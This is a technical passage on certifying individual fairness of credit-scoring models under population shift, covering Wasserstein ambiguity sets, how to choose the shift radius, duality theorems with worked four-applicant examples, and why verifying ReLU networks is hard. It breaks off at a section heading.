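With γ at 0.0025, the loss guarantee does not cover the new population, because a rise of 0.3 in everyone's income score is a shift of 0.09 in squared fair distance. Raising γ to 0.09 would include the new population but would not reveal the problem there. The new applicants all still score 0.5, so their loss has not changed, and the shift uses all of γ, leaving none for a search among comparable people. With the larger γ, people at opposite ends of the index and 0.28 apart in income would also count as comparable, so a model that used income sensibly could appear unfair. A single γ cannot be large enough to cover a realistic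 change in the population and also small enough to define who is comparable.

### Limits on averages

The figure of 0.063 is above zero, even though the local violation is zero for every applicant in that year, because the counterpart guarantee limits movement only on average. A person at income score 0.8 and index 1 is at a fair distance of 0.316 from each applicant and scores 0.4 higher. If about 16% of applicants are paired with such a person and the rest with themselves, the average distance is 0.05 and the average difference in score is 0.063.

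In this respect the counterpart guarantee is stricter than a check on each person within radius δ, as Yurochkin and Sun point out. It also counts against the model differences between people who are more than six times the similarity radius apart, which a lender could fairly object to. In other respects it is weaker than the original definition of individual fairness, because it averages the differences instead of limiting each one and applies at a single value of δ rather than at every distance.

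The shift guarantee involves a similar choice, the order of the Wasserstein distance, which Wicker and colleagues leave open. The order is a number p that determines how heavily long moves count. Each person's distance moved is raised to the power p, and the average of the results must be at most γ to the power p. With γ at 0.05 and p = 1, one person in ten can move by 0.5 if nobody else moves, but with p = 2, only one in a hundred can. If p is infinite, no one can move further than γ, as *From Fragile to Certified* notes for group fairness. Ehyaei and colleagues treat limits on each person and limits on the average as two separate kinds of robust optimization. A higher order rules out populations in which a few people change drastically, but ε still limits only the average violation in the populations that remain.

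### What an average can hide

An average violation of 0.05 can mean a violation of 0.05 for everyone, or 0.5 for one person in ten and none for the rest. By Markov's inequality, the share of people with a violation of t or more is at most the average divided by t, because violations are never negative. An average of 0.05 therefore allows up to 0.05 / 0.5 = 10% of people to have a violation of 0.5 or more. Among 10,000 applicants, that is up to 1,000 people whose score could change by at least half the scale if they were replaced by someone comparable. To guarantee a share below 1%, the lender would need an average below 0.005.

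Yurochkin and Sun use this inequality to connect the counterpart guarantee with fairness to individuals. The guarantee covers the pairing that gives every applicant the worst counterpart within distance δ, so the average local violation is at most ε. Markov's inequality then limits how many people can have a large violation. With the shift guarantee, the same limit holds in every population within γ. The limit doesn't give a useful bound for any particular person, since one applicant in a sample of 1,000 could have a violation of 0.5 even if the average were only 0.0005.

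The large violations may also fall mainly on one group. Wicker and colleagues measured how far the average local violation differed between men and women. The difference was 0.042 for a network that predicted employment and was trained to be fair around sampled individuals. Their upper bound on the average violation for such a network was 0.040. If both figures come from the same settings and the numbers of men and women were about equal, the averages were roughly 0.02 for one sex and 0.06 for the other. Training against the worst shifted population reduced the difference to 0.000 on all three census tasks, but it also reduced the average bound to 0.002 or less, so there was little unfairness left that could differ between men and women.

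A guarantee for each person avoids the problem. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes a training method that provably ensures individual fairness for every possible input. In the same study, ordinary training violated individual fairness in more than 74% of the tested cases on a law-school dataset and about 3% on a census dataset. Counting violations this way is often more informative than an average, but the count depends on how large a difference qualifies as a violation. Like any global guarantee, a proof for every possible input can reduce accuracy and require a great deal of computation.

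### Matching the guarantee to its user

An auditor investigating a complaint about a model already in use can start with the counterpart guarantee. Checking it requires no outcome data, and a successful search for violations identifies specific pairs of people whom the model treats differently. Vidal and Ferry distinguish this kind of auditing, which looks for a violation, from verification, which proves that none exists. An unsuccessful search does not prove that the guarantee holds, since the auditor may have missed the worst pair.

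Statistical tests have a similar weakness. Maity and colleagues presume that a model is fair unless the data show otherwise. Suppose the average loss ratio is 1.4, with a standard deviation of 1. With 25 people, the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 1.07, below the threshold of 1.25, and the model passes. With 400 people, it is 1.32, and the model fails. An auditor should therefore report the interval and the sample size as well as the verdict. Of the three guarantees, only the shift guarantee is designed for approving a model for another state or a later year, and that approval should rest on a proven upper bound.

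During training, the loss guarantee is attractive because it penalises error and unfairness together, and a constant or backwards model cannot satisfy it. The counterpart guarantee suits a developer who wants to control error and unfairness separately. Before releasing the model to a new population, the developer should still compute the shift guarantee, because a model can do well on the other two guarantees and poorly on this one.

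A refused applicant can learn little about their own case from any of the three averages, because they may be among the 10% with a large violation. The relevant number is the local violation at the applicant's own features, which the lender can bound when it makes the decision. For example, if the applicant scored 0.48 against a cut-off of 0.5 and the proven bound on the violation is 0.01, no comparable person would have been accepted. If the bound is 0.2, a comparable person might have been accepted, so the applicant has a reason to ask for a human review.

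## Choosing the range of populations to guard against

A lender who wants to approve a model for another state or a later year has to specify the ambiguity set, which is the set of populations the shift guarantee covers. The lender defines it by choosing the kind of distance between populations, the transport cost of changing one person, the order p and the shift radius γ. A narrow set makes a small ε easy to certify, but next year's applicants may fall outside it. If the set is wide, applicants who will never exist may lead the lender to reject a good model.

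### Reweighting people or moving them

Early work guarded against the set of all populations that matched a few summary figures, such as the mean and variance of income. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that very different populations can share a mean and variance, so these sets always include implausible ones. Newer sets contain the populations within a given distance, or radius, of the sample, and shrink to the sample itself as the radius falls to zero.

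One way to define "near" is to compare weights. The sample gives each of its n people weight 1/n, and a new population gives person i some other weight wᵢ. Two common measures of the difference are

chi-squared divergence = average of (n wᵢ − 1)² over the sample,

Kullback–Leibler divergence = sum of wᵢ log(n wᵢ) over the sample.

Suppose a tenth of the sampled applicants are self-employed, and next year a fifth are. The weight of each self-employed applicant doubles, and everyone else's is multiplied by 8/9. The chi-squared divergence is 0.1 × 1² + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 0.11, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.04. A set defined by either divergence covers the change if its radius is at least the corresponding value. Such sets suit changes in the proportions of applicant types already in the sample. Yurochkin and colleagues mention earlier work in which a chi-squared set kept training from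 neglecting minority groups.

However, reweighting cannot introduce a kind of applicant that was never seen. In the earlier example where every income score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, no choice of weights produces an applicant at 0.8, so both divergences are infinite. They can be infinite even between two samples from the same population, if incomes are recorded so precisely that no two people match. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, note that the Wasserstein distance generally stays finite in such cases. It also accounts for how different people are, whereas a divergence treats moving weight from an income of 0.50 to 0.51 like moving it from 0.50 to 0.99.

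Some other measures do allow new people. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations give to any event. With a radius of 0.1, a tenth of the applicants can be replaced by anyone, however implausible. A Wasserstein ball counts larger changes more heavily, which tends to produce more believable populations. In a test on uncertain demand, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compared the worst cases from a Wasserstein ball with those from a divergence called Burg entropy. The Wasserstein ones looked more realistic, while some of the Burg entropy ones were split into disconnected pieces.

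### The price of changing one person

The lender can choose almost any transport cost that is never negative and is zero when nothing changes. The units matter first, because they determine how large a change a given γ allows. If 1 on the income scale stands for $200,000, a γ of 0.1 lets everyone's income change by $20,000. If 1 stands for $100,000, the same γ allows only $10,000. A certificate that gives γ without the scale of each feature can't be interpreted.

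The lender can also forbid some changes by giving them infinite cost. The loss guarantee already keeps outcomes fixed this way. *From Fragile to Certified* also keeps protected groups fixed, and proves that every population in the ball then has the same share of each combination of group and outcome as the sample. If 5% of the sampled applicants are Black and repaid their loans, the share is 5% throughout the ball, however large γ is. The ball therefore excludes populations in which a minority's share of applicants has grown, but a reweighting set can include them.

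The same result shows that small groups can change a great deal. All the groups share one allowance for movement, and each group's movement counts against it in proportion to the group's size. With p = 1 and γ = 0.1, that 5% of applicants may move by an average of 2, twice the length of the income scale, if nobody else moves.

### The order p

For order p, the average of (distance moved)ᵖ must be at most γᵖ. For γ = 0.1, the table shows the largest share of people who can move a given distance if everyone else stays put.

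| Distance moved | p = 1 | p = 2 | p infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | everyone | everyone | everyone |
| 0.2 | 50% | 25% | nobody |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4% | nobody |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | nobody |

The last row matters for yes-or-no features. If the data record sex as 0 or 1, changing it moves a person a distance of 1. The share of women can therefore rise by ten percentage points at p = 1, by one point at p = 2, and not at all at infinite p. An infinite p suits a population in which everyone changes a little, for example through wage growth. A lender opening a branch in a new region needs a low p, because some applicants there may be very different from earlier applicants.

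For the same γ, the ball with p = 1 contains the ball with p = 2, which contains the ball with infinite p. A certificate for p = 1 therefore holds for any larger p, but a certificate for a larger p may not hold for p = 1. The measured distance between two populations depends on p. If a tenth of the people move by 1, the distance is 0.1 at p = 1, 0.32 at p = 2 and 1 at infinite p. A lender who sets γ from past shifts should measure them at the same p as the certificate.

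At p = 1, a single person can move a distance of nγ if nobody else moves. In one test with 50 people and a γ of 0.05, Wicker and colleagues considered moves of up to 2.4 for one person. With 1,000 people and a γ of 0.1, one person could move by 100. For some losses, no worst population exists as a result. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives an example in which populations inside the ball come ever closer to the worst average but none reaches it. Such outliers do less harm to a fairness guarantee than to a financial one, because a violation cannot exceed 1 when scores run from 0 to 1. One person in 1,000 can therefore raise the average violation by at most 0.001, however far that person moves.

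### Sets that respect a causal model

A Wasserstein ball limits how much people's attributes change, but it doesn't require the changes to be consistent with each other. If education rises with age among the sampled applicants, a large enough ball includes populations in which it falls with age. The causal metric of Ehyaei and colleagues changes how the distance between people is measured. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) instead use a causal model to decide which populations to include, in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*.

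In their example, age equals a background term U_A, and education equals α times age plus another background term, U_E. The set includes only populations that these equations could produce with the same α and with U_A and U_E still independent. Applicants may become older on average, or better educated at every age, but the slope between age and education cannot change.

These populations lie inside the ordinary ball of the same radius. They also lie inside an intermediate set that uses only the causal graph (which features influence which) and ignores how strong the influences are. Ehyaei and colleagues compared the worst averages over the two causal sets. For the squared difference between age and education, the worst average was 5.5% higher with the graph alone at a radius of 0.1, and 29.6% higher at 0.4. For the sum of age and education, it was only about 1% higher even at 0.4. How much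 the equations help depends on the quantity the lender wants to bound.

The equations can also exclude changes that do happen. If a reform gives extra schooling only to younger applicants, U_E then depends on age, and the new population lies outside the set at any radius. A relaxed version of the set replaces the strict rule with a penalty for breaking it. The relaxed set contains the strict one and lies inside the ordinary ball, so a lender can use it to allow for some error in the causal model.

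### Setting the radius

Wicker and colleagues recommend using domain knowledge to set γ. For example, a credit analyst may expect every income score to rise by 0.03, and 5% of applicants to come from postcodes whose index is 0.4 higher. At p = 1, those changes shift applicants by at most 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.05 on average, so a γ of 0.05 covers the forecast.

A lender who trusts the forecast can also move the centre of the ball. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, proves that the usual guarantee holds around any centre, provided the ball contains the true population with the required probability. The lender could add the expected rise to every sampled income and choose a γ that covers only the error in the forecast.

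Past populations offer a more objective guide. To bound how unfair their Californian models could be elsewhere, Wicker and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distances between pairs of states and took the upper quartile, the value that a quarter of the distances exceed. This was about 0.15 for the employment task and 0.4 for health coverage. The shifts between years from 2015 to 2021 were smaller.

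Because these radii are upper quartiles, a quarter of the pairs of states lie further apart, and a certificate may not hold between them. A developer in California also needs to know how far other states are from California, which the quartile for all pairs does not show. Wicker and colleagues use a default γ of 0.1 in their experiments, which is smaller than either measured value.

Measured distances also include sampling error, since even two samples from the same state lie some distance apart. According to *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018), the average distance between two equally large samples can be up to twice the average distance between one sample and the population it came from. To estimate this error, a lender can split one state's records at random and measure the distance between the halves. If the halves are 0.1 apart, a distance of 0.15 between similarly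 sized samples from two states is weak evidence of a real difference.

Conformal calibration can turn a lender's record of past shifts into a radius with a stated reliability. Suppose the lender has measured 19 year-to-year shifts and sets the radius to the largest. If the next shift is equally likely to hold any rank among the 20, the radius will cover it with 95% probability. That condition fails if shifts are growing over time. Guo tested learned and calibrated radii on inventory and investment problems and found that they can improve reliability but do not necessarily give smaller radii or better decisions.

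### What sampling theory can and cannot do

Statistical theory offers a formula for γ that needs no past shifts. For large samples, Guo gives it as

γ = (log(c₁/β) / (c₂ n))^(1/m), for two or more features,

where m is the number of features, 1 − β is the probability that the ball contains the population the sample came from, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on m and on how common extreme values are.

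The exponent 1/m makes this radius very large when there are many features. Ignoring constants, a sample of 1,000 people gives a radius of 0.1 with three features, 0.5 with ten and 0.71 with twenty. Halving the radius with ten features requires 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as many people. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) states that this rate cannot be improved in general. With many features, most people in the population differ noticeably from everyone in the sample, so turning the sample distribution into the population distribution requires moving probability over long distances.

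Causal sets avoid much of this problem. Ehyaei and colleagues recover each person's background terms, treat the terms as independent, and recombine them to build a better centre for the set. When each feature has a single background term and there are enough features, the radius shrinks as n^(−1/(2p)), and adding more features does not slow this rate. With p = 1 and 1,000 people, the radius is about 0.03, again without the constants. If the causal model is wrong, the improvement may disappear.

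The formula also covers only sampling error, not a change in the population. To cover both, a lender would have to add the two radii, and with ten features the sampling radius could be much larger than the measured shifts between states. But a guarantee about the average violation does not require the ball to contain the population. Wicker and colleagues choose γ for the shift alone and allow for sampling error separately, with a margin from Hoeffding's inequality that does not depend on the number of features.

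### The cost of measuring distances

For two samples of equal size, computing the Wasserstein distance means finding the one-to-one matching of people with the lowest total cost. With one feature and p ≥ 1, this is easy because sorting both samples and pairing people in order gives the best matching. With several features, two samples of ten people can be matched in 3,628,800 ways. Standard exact algorithms avoid trying every matching, but their running time can grow with the cube of the sample size. Samples of 10,000 people can therefore take 1,000 times as long as samples of 1,000, and they involve 100 million distances between individuals. Comparing every pair of datasets for one Folktables task would require computing the Wasserstein distance more than 32,000 times.

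Sinkhorn's algorithm is a faster approximation that adds a penalty to spread each person's weight over several matches. The resulting plan has a transport cost at least as high as the best plan's, so a lender who uses it to set γ will tend to choose too large a radius rather than too small. The lender needs these calculations only to choose γ and to check later whether new applicants are still within that radius. Bounding the violation doesn't require them, because the bound limits people's movements directly.

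### When the right answer changes

The same features can also come to predict a different outcome, and a ball around people's features does not capture this kind of change. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied census and traffic data and found 169 pairs of populations where a model lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy when moved from one to the other. In 87% of these pairs, they attributed more than half of the loss to a change in how features relate to the outcome.

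Their example of moving an income model from California to Puerto Rico suggests why. The model lost 10.3 points of accuracy, 89% of which they attributed to the changed relation between features and income. After they added a feature for how well people speak English, the loss fell to 2.1 points. The original features left out something that affected income differently in the two places. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) also attributes such changes to missing variables, and warns that the original data may then contain little information about the new population.

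The evidence on changes over time is mixed. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) compared census data from different years within states. By its measure, the share of people earning more than $50,000 shifted by about 0.1, while every other variable shifted by less than 0.01. A ball based on features alone would treat those years as nearly identical. But for health coverage between 2010 and 2017, Liu and colleagues attributed only 13% of the lost accuracy to a change in the relation between features and outcome.

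A shift guarantee stays true when the relation between features and outcomes changes, because the local violation depends only on the model's outputs. But the change can make the guarantee less useful, because the model may become inaccurate and the fair metric may go out of date. For example, if floods begin to damage homes in some postcodes, the neighbourhood index may become more relevant to repayment, and applicants at opposite ends of it may no longer deserve the same score.

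A loss guarantee depends on outcomes, so it must also allow for a change in the relationship between features and outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) puts a separate Wasserstein ball around the outcomes of people with the same features. With a radius of 0.05, a repayment rate of 90% among such people could fall to 85%. This second radius is hard to choose when the old data contain little information about that relationship in the new population. Liu and colleagues found that even a small amount of data from the new population helps a lot, so a lender entering a new state may do better to collect some before relying on a larger ball.

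### Is the worst population realistic?

The worst population in any of these sets may never occur. The average violation is highest only if people change in exactly the directions that make the model most unfair, and real applicants have no reason to do so. Some of the populations may even be impossible. The calculation of Wicker and colleagues lets every feature vary continuously, so it can include someone whose sex is coded as 0.3 when only 0 and 1 have a meaning. Ehyaei and colleagues warn that training against unrealistic populations makes a model too cautious and reduces its accuracy.

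The guarantee holds despite this objection, which concerns what we give up to get it. If the worst average violation in the ball is 0.05, the average violation is at most 0.05 for every population in it. Kuhn and colleagues defend focusing on the worst case by citing ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix. A regulator might reasonably share that preference when other people bear the risk, but it doesn't help decide how large γ should be.

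Some evidence suggests that the worst populations are not far-fetched. Wicker and colleagues searched the ball for populations with large violations and found that the result closely tracked the worst figure for any real state. But this comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because their figures for real states were proven upper bounds, so the actual violations there may have been lower, and the search may have missed worse populations inside the ball.

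Another response is to remove implausible populations from the set. Researchers outside fairness have tried requiring distributions to be smooth, symmetric or single-peaked, but *Distributionally robust optimization with polynomial densities* (2018) describes the resulting models as still too conservative. A lender can use more specific knowledge, by inspecting the worst population that a search finds and asking someone who knows the market whether such people could apply. If they could not, the lender can give the impossible changes infinite cost and repeat the calculation. If they resemble applicants in a neighbouring state, the lender has good reason to take the result seriously.

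## Turning the worst population into a solvable problem

Once a lender has chosen an ambiguity set, the certificate has to hold for the worst population in it. Wicker and colleagues state the task as computing a provable upper bound on the average violation in any population in the set. The lender can't check every population, because there are infinitely many even around a sample of four applicants. Each applicant can move any distance in any direction, and the people whom one record represents can move to different places. A theorem from optimization lets the lender instead choose a single number and run a separate, smaller search for each person in the sample.

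### A price on movement

The idea is to charge for movement instead of limiting it. Let λ be the price per unit of movement, x₁ to xₙ the observed people, v the local violation and d the distance moved. For each observed person, define

m(xᵢ) = the largest value of v(x′) − λ d(xᵢ, x′)ᵖ over all positions x′.

This is the most violation that moving the person can produce, after subtracting the price of the move. It is never below v(xᵢ), because staying put is free. For every λ of at least 0 and every population P within γ of the sample,

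average of v in P ≤ λγᵖ + average of m(xᵢ) over the sample.

To see why, take any such P and form it by moving the sample in the way that minimizes the average of d(xᵢ, x′)ᵖ, where each move starts at some xᵢ and ends at some x′. By the definition of m, v(x′) is at most m(xᵢ) + λ d(xᵢ, x′)ᵖ for each move. Averaging over all the moves shows that the average violation in P is at most the average of m(xᵢ) plus λ times the average of d(xᵢ, x′)ᵖ. That last average is at most γᵖ because P lies in the ball.

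This result is called weak duality, and Blanchet and Murthy (2016) derive it in much the same way in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*. It requires very little of the model, and *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* notes that it holds without the continuity condition that stronger results use. It also makes every λ safe, because a poor choice can make the lender's certificate too high but never too low.

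### Four applicants

Suppose the violation is 0 below a threshold and 1 at or above it. Four sampled applicants are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 short of the threshold. With γ = 0.2 and p = 1, the average move can be at most 0.2, so the four moves can total at most 0.8.

If each applicant has to move whole, the budget of 0.8 is enough to move the nearest two across, which takes 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Moving three would take at least 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2. At most two of the four applicants can therefore have a violation of 1, so the largest possible average is 0.5.

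But each record represents many people, 100 if the lender expects 400 applicants, and they don't all have to change in the same way. The remaining 0.2 is a third of what the third record needs, so a third of its people can cross. The average violation is then (1 + 1 + 1/3) / 4 = 0.583.

Weak duality shows that no population in the ball is worse. For each applicant, only two options matter, staying put or moving just far enough to cross, so m is the larger of 0 and 1 − λ × distance. With λ = 1/0.6, or about 1.667, m is 0.667 for the first applicant, 0.333 for the second and 0 for the other two, for an average of 0.25. Adding λγ = 0.333 gives an upper bound of 0.583. One population reaches this bound, so it is the exact worst case.

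Other values of λ give valid but looser bounds:

| λ | λγ | Average of m | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.583 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the penalty λ per unit of distance is 1, crossing is worthwhile for the nearest three applicants, and the average movement would be 0.3, which is more than γ. When λ is 2, crossing is worthwhile only for the nearest two, and the average movement would be 0.15, which is less than γ. The best λ lies between these values, where the third applicant's gain from crossing equals the penalty. Blanchet and Murthy show that the same pattern holds whenever the violation is either 0 or 1. Everyone closer than 1/λ crosses, everyone further away stays, and people at exactly 1/λ may be split between crossing and staying. In a large population with nobody at exactly that distance, the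 worst average is the share of people within 1/λ of the region where the violation is 1.

The order p changes the answer considerably. With p = 2 and the same γ, the squared distances can total at most 0.16. Moving the first applicant uses 0.04, and the remaining 0.12 is enough to move three quarters of the second record's weight, so the worst average is 0.4375. With p infinite, there is no penalty on distance. The formula in *From Fragile to Certified* lets each person move up to γ and averages the worst results, which gives 0.25 here because only the first applicant can cross.

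### When the best bound is exact

In the example, the lowest bound equals the true worst average. Strong duality is the theorem that this holds in general:

worst average in the ball = the smallest value of λγᵖ + average of m(xᵢ), over all λ ≥ 0.

Blanchet and Murthy proved a version of it in 2016. Gao and Kleywegt published an independent proof a few days later, in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*.

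Varying γ in the example shows why. The worst average is 0 at γ = 0, 0.25 at 0.05, 0.5 at 0.15, 0.75 at 0.3 and 1 at 0.55, with straight lines in between. The curve gets flatter as γ grows because the moves that use up the least γ come first. For a fixed λ, the bound is a straight line in γ that never falls below this curve. With λ = 1.667 the line is 0.25 + 1.667γ, which coincides with the curve from γ = 0.15 to γ = 0.3. Because the curve never bends upwards, at each γ above zero one of these lines touches it. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build their proof on this property.

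If each record had to move entirely or not at all, the curve would rise in steps, and straight lines that stay above it could not touch most of its points. The best bound at γ = 0.2 would still be 0.583, although the worst average would be only 0.5.

The straight line also gives a bound at every shift radius from a single calculation. A lender who has certified 0.583 at γ = 0.2 can tell a regulator who prefers γ = 0.4 that the average violation is at most 0.25 + 1.667 × 0.4 = 0.917, although a fresh calculation would give a tighter bound of 0.85. The slope also shows how sensitive the certificate is to γ, since near 0.2 each extra 0.01 adds about 0.017 to the bound.

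The early proofs hold only under certain conditions. Blanchet and Murthy require the violation to take the higher value wherever it jumps. The example meets this condition because the violation is already 1 at the crossing point, but a model that gives yes-or-no answers may not. Suppose a lender accepts everyone with an income score of at least 0.5, and people within 0.05 of each other count as similar. Anyone scoring slightly below 0.55 is similar to someone the lender refuses, so their violation is 1. At exactly 0.55 the violation is 0, the lower value, so the condition fails.

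Gao and Kleywegt add that the quantity being averaged must not grow faster than dᵖ, or the worst average is infinite for any γ above zero. This condition matters for losses, which can grow without limit, unlike a violation between 0 and 1. The squared error of a linear model grows with the square of the distance, so with p = 1 and unbounded features, a guarantee on that loss would be worthless.

Zhang and colleagues later removed most of the conditions. They require only that staying put have zero cost, and that choosing the worst move for each person separately give the same average as choosing all the moves together. The second condition always holds for a finite sample, so the yes-or-no model above causes no difficulty. The theorem can still fail when γ is zero. If the only observed person has a violation of 0 and everyone else, however close, has a violation of 1, the true average at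 γ = 0 is 0 but the formula gives 1, which errs on the safe side by overstating the violation.

The same method works for the other two guarantees. For the loss guarantee, Yurochkin and colleagues replace v with the loss and use the squared fair distance as the transport cost. For the counterpart guarantee, Yurochkin and Sun replace v(x′) with the difference in output between the applicant and x′. This gives a short proof of the 0.063 in the earlier example, where the most damaging counterpart scored 0.4 higher than each applicant and was 0.316 away. With a penalty of 0.4 / 0.316 = 1.265 per unit of distance, that counterpart's penalty exactly cancels its extra 0.4, and no other counterpart does better. Every m is therefore 0, and the bound is 1.265 × 0.05 = 0.063.

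### At most one record splits

In the example's worst population, only one of the four records was split. Gao and Kleywegt prove that whenever a worst population exists, there is one in which at most one record is split, and only between two places. For a sample of 1,000 people, such a population has at most 1,001 distinct positions, few enough for an expert to inspect.

This is because all the records share a single allowance. If two records were both partly moved, the lender could shift allowance to the one that produced more violation per unit of allowance, until one record was either fully moved or not moved at all. If both produced the same amount per unit, the lender could make the same shift without changing the total violation.

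Moving records whole therefore understates the worst average by at most 1/n of the violation's range. Sending all of the split record to the nearer of its two places keeps the population within γ and changes only that record's contribution. With violations between 0 and 1, the error is at most 0.25 for four applicants (it was 0.083 in the example) and at most 0.001 for 1,000. Dividing each record into K equal copies divides this bound by K. Three copies are enough to make the four-applicant answer exact, because seven of the twelve copies can cross.

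An error of 0.001 seldom matters for its size, but its direction matters because a search over whole records gives a lower bound. The lender can't use that bound as a certificate without adding the possible error. Yurochkin and colleagues define an "unfair map" that moves each whole record to its worst position at the best λ, and they describe the result as the solution to the auditor's problem. This is correct only when no record has to be split. In the example, the third applicant's two options are equally good at λ = 1.667. If the map moves this applicant, the average violation is 0.75, but the population is at a distance of 0.3, which is outside the ball. If the map doesn't move the applicant, the average is 0.5. This makes little difference to the map's main purpose, which is to find where a model is unfair.

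### When different people are at distance zero

Blanchet and Murthy also assume that the transport cost is zero only between identical people. A causal metric violates this assumption because it puts counterfactual twins at distance zero even though they differ. This matters when the fair metric sets the transport cost, as in the loss guarantee. It does not affect the shift guarantee, which uses an ordinary distance.

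The duality theorem of Ehyaei and colleagues covers this case, using the same background terms as their metric. Changing a sensitive attribute is free, so the worst population can give everyone whichever value does the most damage. What remains is a problem about the other background terms, where distance zero does mean no difference. In the resulting formula, the search for each observed person has two stages:

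1. Replace the person with any of their twins, at no cost.
2. Change the twin's other background terms, at a price of λ per unit of distanceᵖ.

(The theorem as printed attaches the exponent p to λ instead of the distance. This looks like a slip, since the paper's own explanation attaches it to the distance.)

The man from the earlier causal model has education 1 and income 1, and his twin is a woman with education 0 and income −2. Suppose p = 1 and the model's loss is 1 for anyone with an income of −2.1 or less and 0 for everyone else. Each unit of education brings two units of income, so the smallest change that takes the man's own record to that income is a 1.55 reduction in education. Starting from his twin, a reduction of 0.05 is enough. His contribution to the bound is therefore 1 − 0.05λ, as long as λ is below 20. A search that skipped the twins would give 1 − 1.55λ, which is zero or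 less once λ passes 0.65, so it would miss the high loss close to his twin.

If the threshold were −2 instead, the twin would already have reached it, so the man would contribute 1 however heavily movement was penalized. The worst average for a sample of such men would then be 1 even with γ = 0. Under a causal transport cost, a shift radius of zero covers both the sample and everyone's twins. A lender who publishes γ should explain this, since most readers will take zero to mean no change at all.

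The claim by Ehyaei and colleagues that twins at distance zero make a new theorem necessary is only partly true. The proof by Zhang and colleagues requires only that the transport cost from a point to itself be zero, so it already covered such pairs for any γ above zero. *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (2023) also allows zero transport cost between different points. The newer theorem mainly adds the two-stage form, which a developer can follow to carry out the search. The older results also help Yurochkin and colleagues, who rely on Blanchet and Murthy's theorem while suggesting a metric that ignores sensitive directions completely and so puts different people at distance zero.

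The second stage needs no search in some simple cases. Suppose the causal model and the score are both linear, p = 1, the loss is the absolute error, and distance is the sum of the changes in the background terms. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that the worst average loss is the average of each person's worst loss among their twins, plus the shift radius γ times the largest effect that one unit of any non-sensitive background term has on the score. For example, suppose the score is 0.1 × education + 0.1 × income, and each unit of education raises income by 2. An extra unit of the background term for education raises the score by 0.3, while an extra unit of the background term for income raises it by only 0.1. The largest effect is 0.3, so a shift radius of 0.1 adds 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to the worst average loss.

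### The search that remains

Most lenders who need a certificate will have a more complicated model, such as a neural network. Choosing λ is still easy because the bound is a convex function of one number, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. Finding m(xᵢ) is harder because it requires maximizing a function that can have many peaks, in as many dimensions as there are features. For the shift guarantee, v(x′) is itself the largest difference in treatment between x′ and anyone similar, so the search has to find both a possible future applicant and a similar person whom the model treats differently.

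Yurochkin and colleagues approximate the search with gradient steps, which repeatedly change a person's features in the direction that most quickly increases the loss minus a penalty for moving, weighted by λ. After each batch of people, their algorithm raises λ if the average move was larger than the limit allows and lowers it if the move was smaller. Yurochkin and Sun use a similar method for differences in output. Both methods are designed for training, where a good approximation is often enough.

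Gradient search is not enough for a certificate, because an error in m can make the result too low. For the four applicants, the violation is flat on either side of the jump, so the gradient is zero and the search leaves everyone in place, returning m = 0 for all four. Since nobody has moved, the algorithm keeps lowering λ until it reaches zero, and the computed worst average is 0 instead of 0.583. Real scores are seldom so flat, and starting the search from several places helps, but the result is still not a proven upper bound.

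The lender can avoid this by replacing each m(xᵢ) with a number that is provably at least as large. The derivation of weak duality still works, and the overestimates raise the certificate by only a limited amount. If all four values in the example were 0.05 too high, the certificate would be 0.633 instead of 0.583. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for all but small networks, so a certificate's usefulness depends largely on how close the overestimates can get to the true values.

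## Bounding the unfairness around one person

A lender needs an upper bound on v(x), the local violation around one person, before it can safely overestimate m(xᵢ). Some methods calculate v(x) almost exactly but may not finish in time on a large network. Others take about as long as scoring the applicant twice, but their bound can be many times too high.

### Why the exact answer can be out of reach

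Many neural networks are built from ReLUs, or rectified linear units. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a ReLU to the total. If the sign of each neuron's total were fixed, the network would be a linear formula, and the lender could easily find the largest difference in score. But the signs can change from one similar person to the next. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

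*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Given a similar applicant with a very different score, two runs of the model are enough to confirm the difference. But no method can quickly find such an applicant, or prove that there is none, for every network unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly.

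This result is about the worst case, so it does not show that a particular lender's network is hard to check. Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 networks from a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. One property was that the system always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their method succeeded because it could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search. A check around one person has a similar advantage, because similar people often differ only a little, so many neurons keep the same sign for all of them. NP-completeness also does not rule out a quick method whose bounds are sometimes too high.

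### Solving for the worst pair

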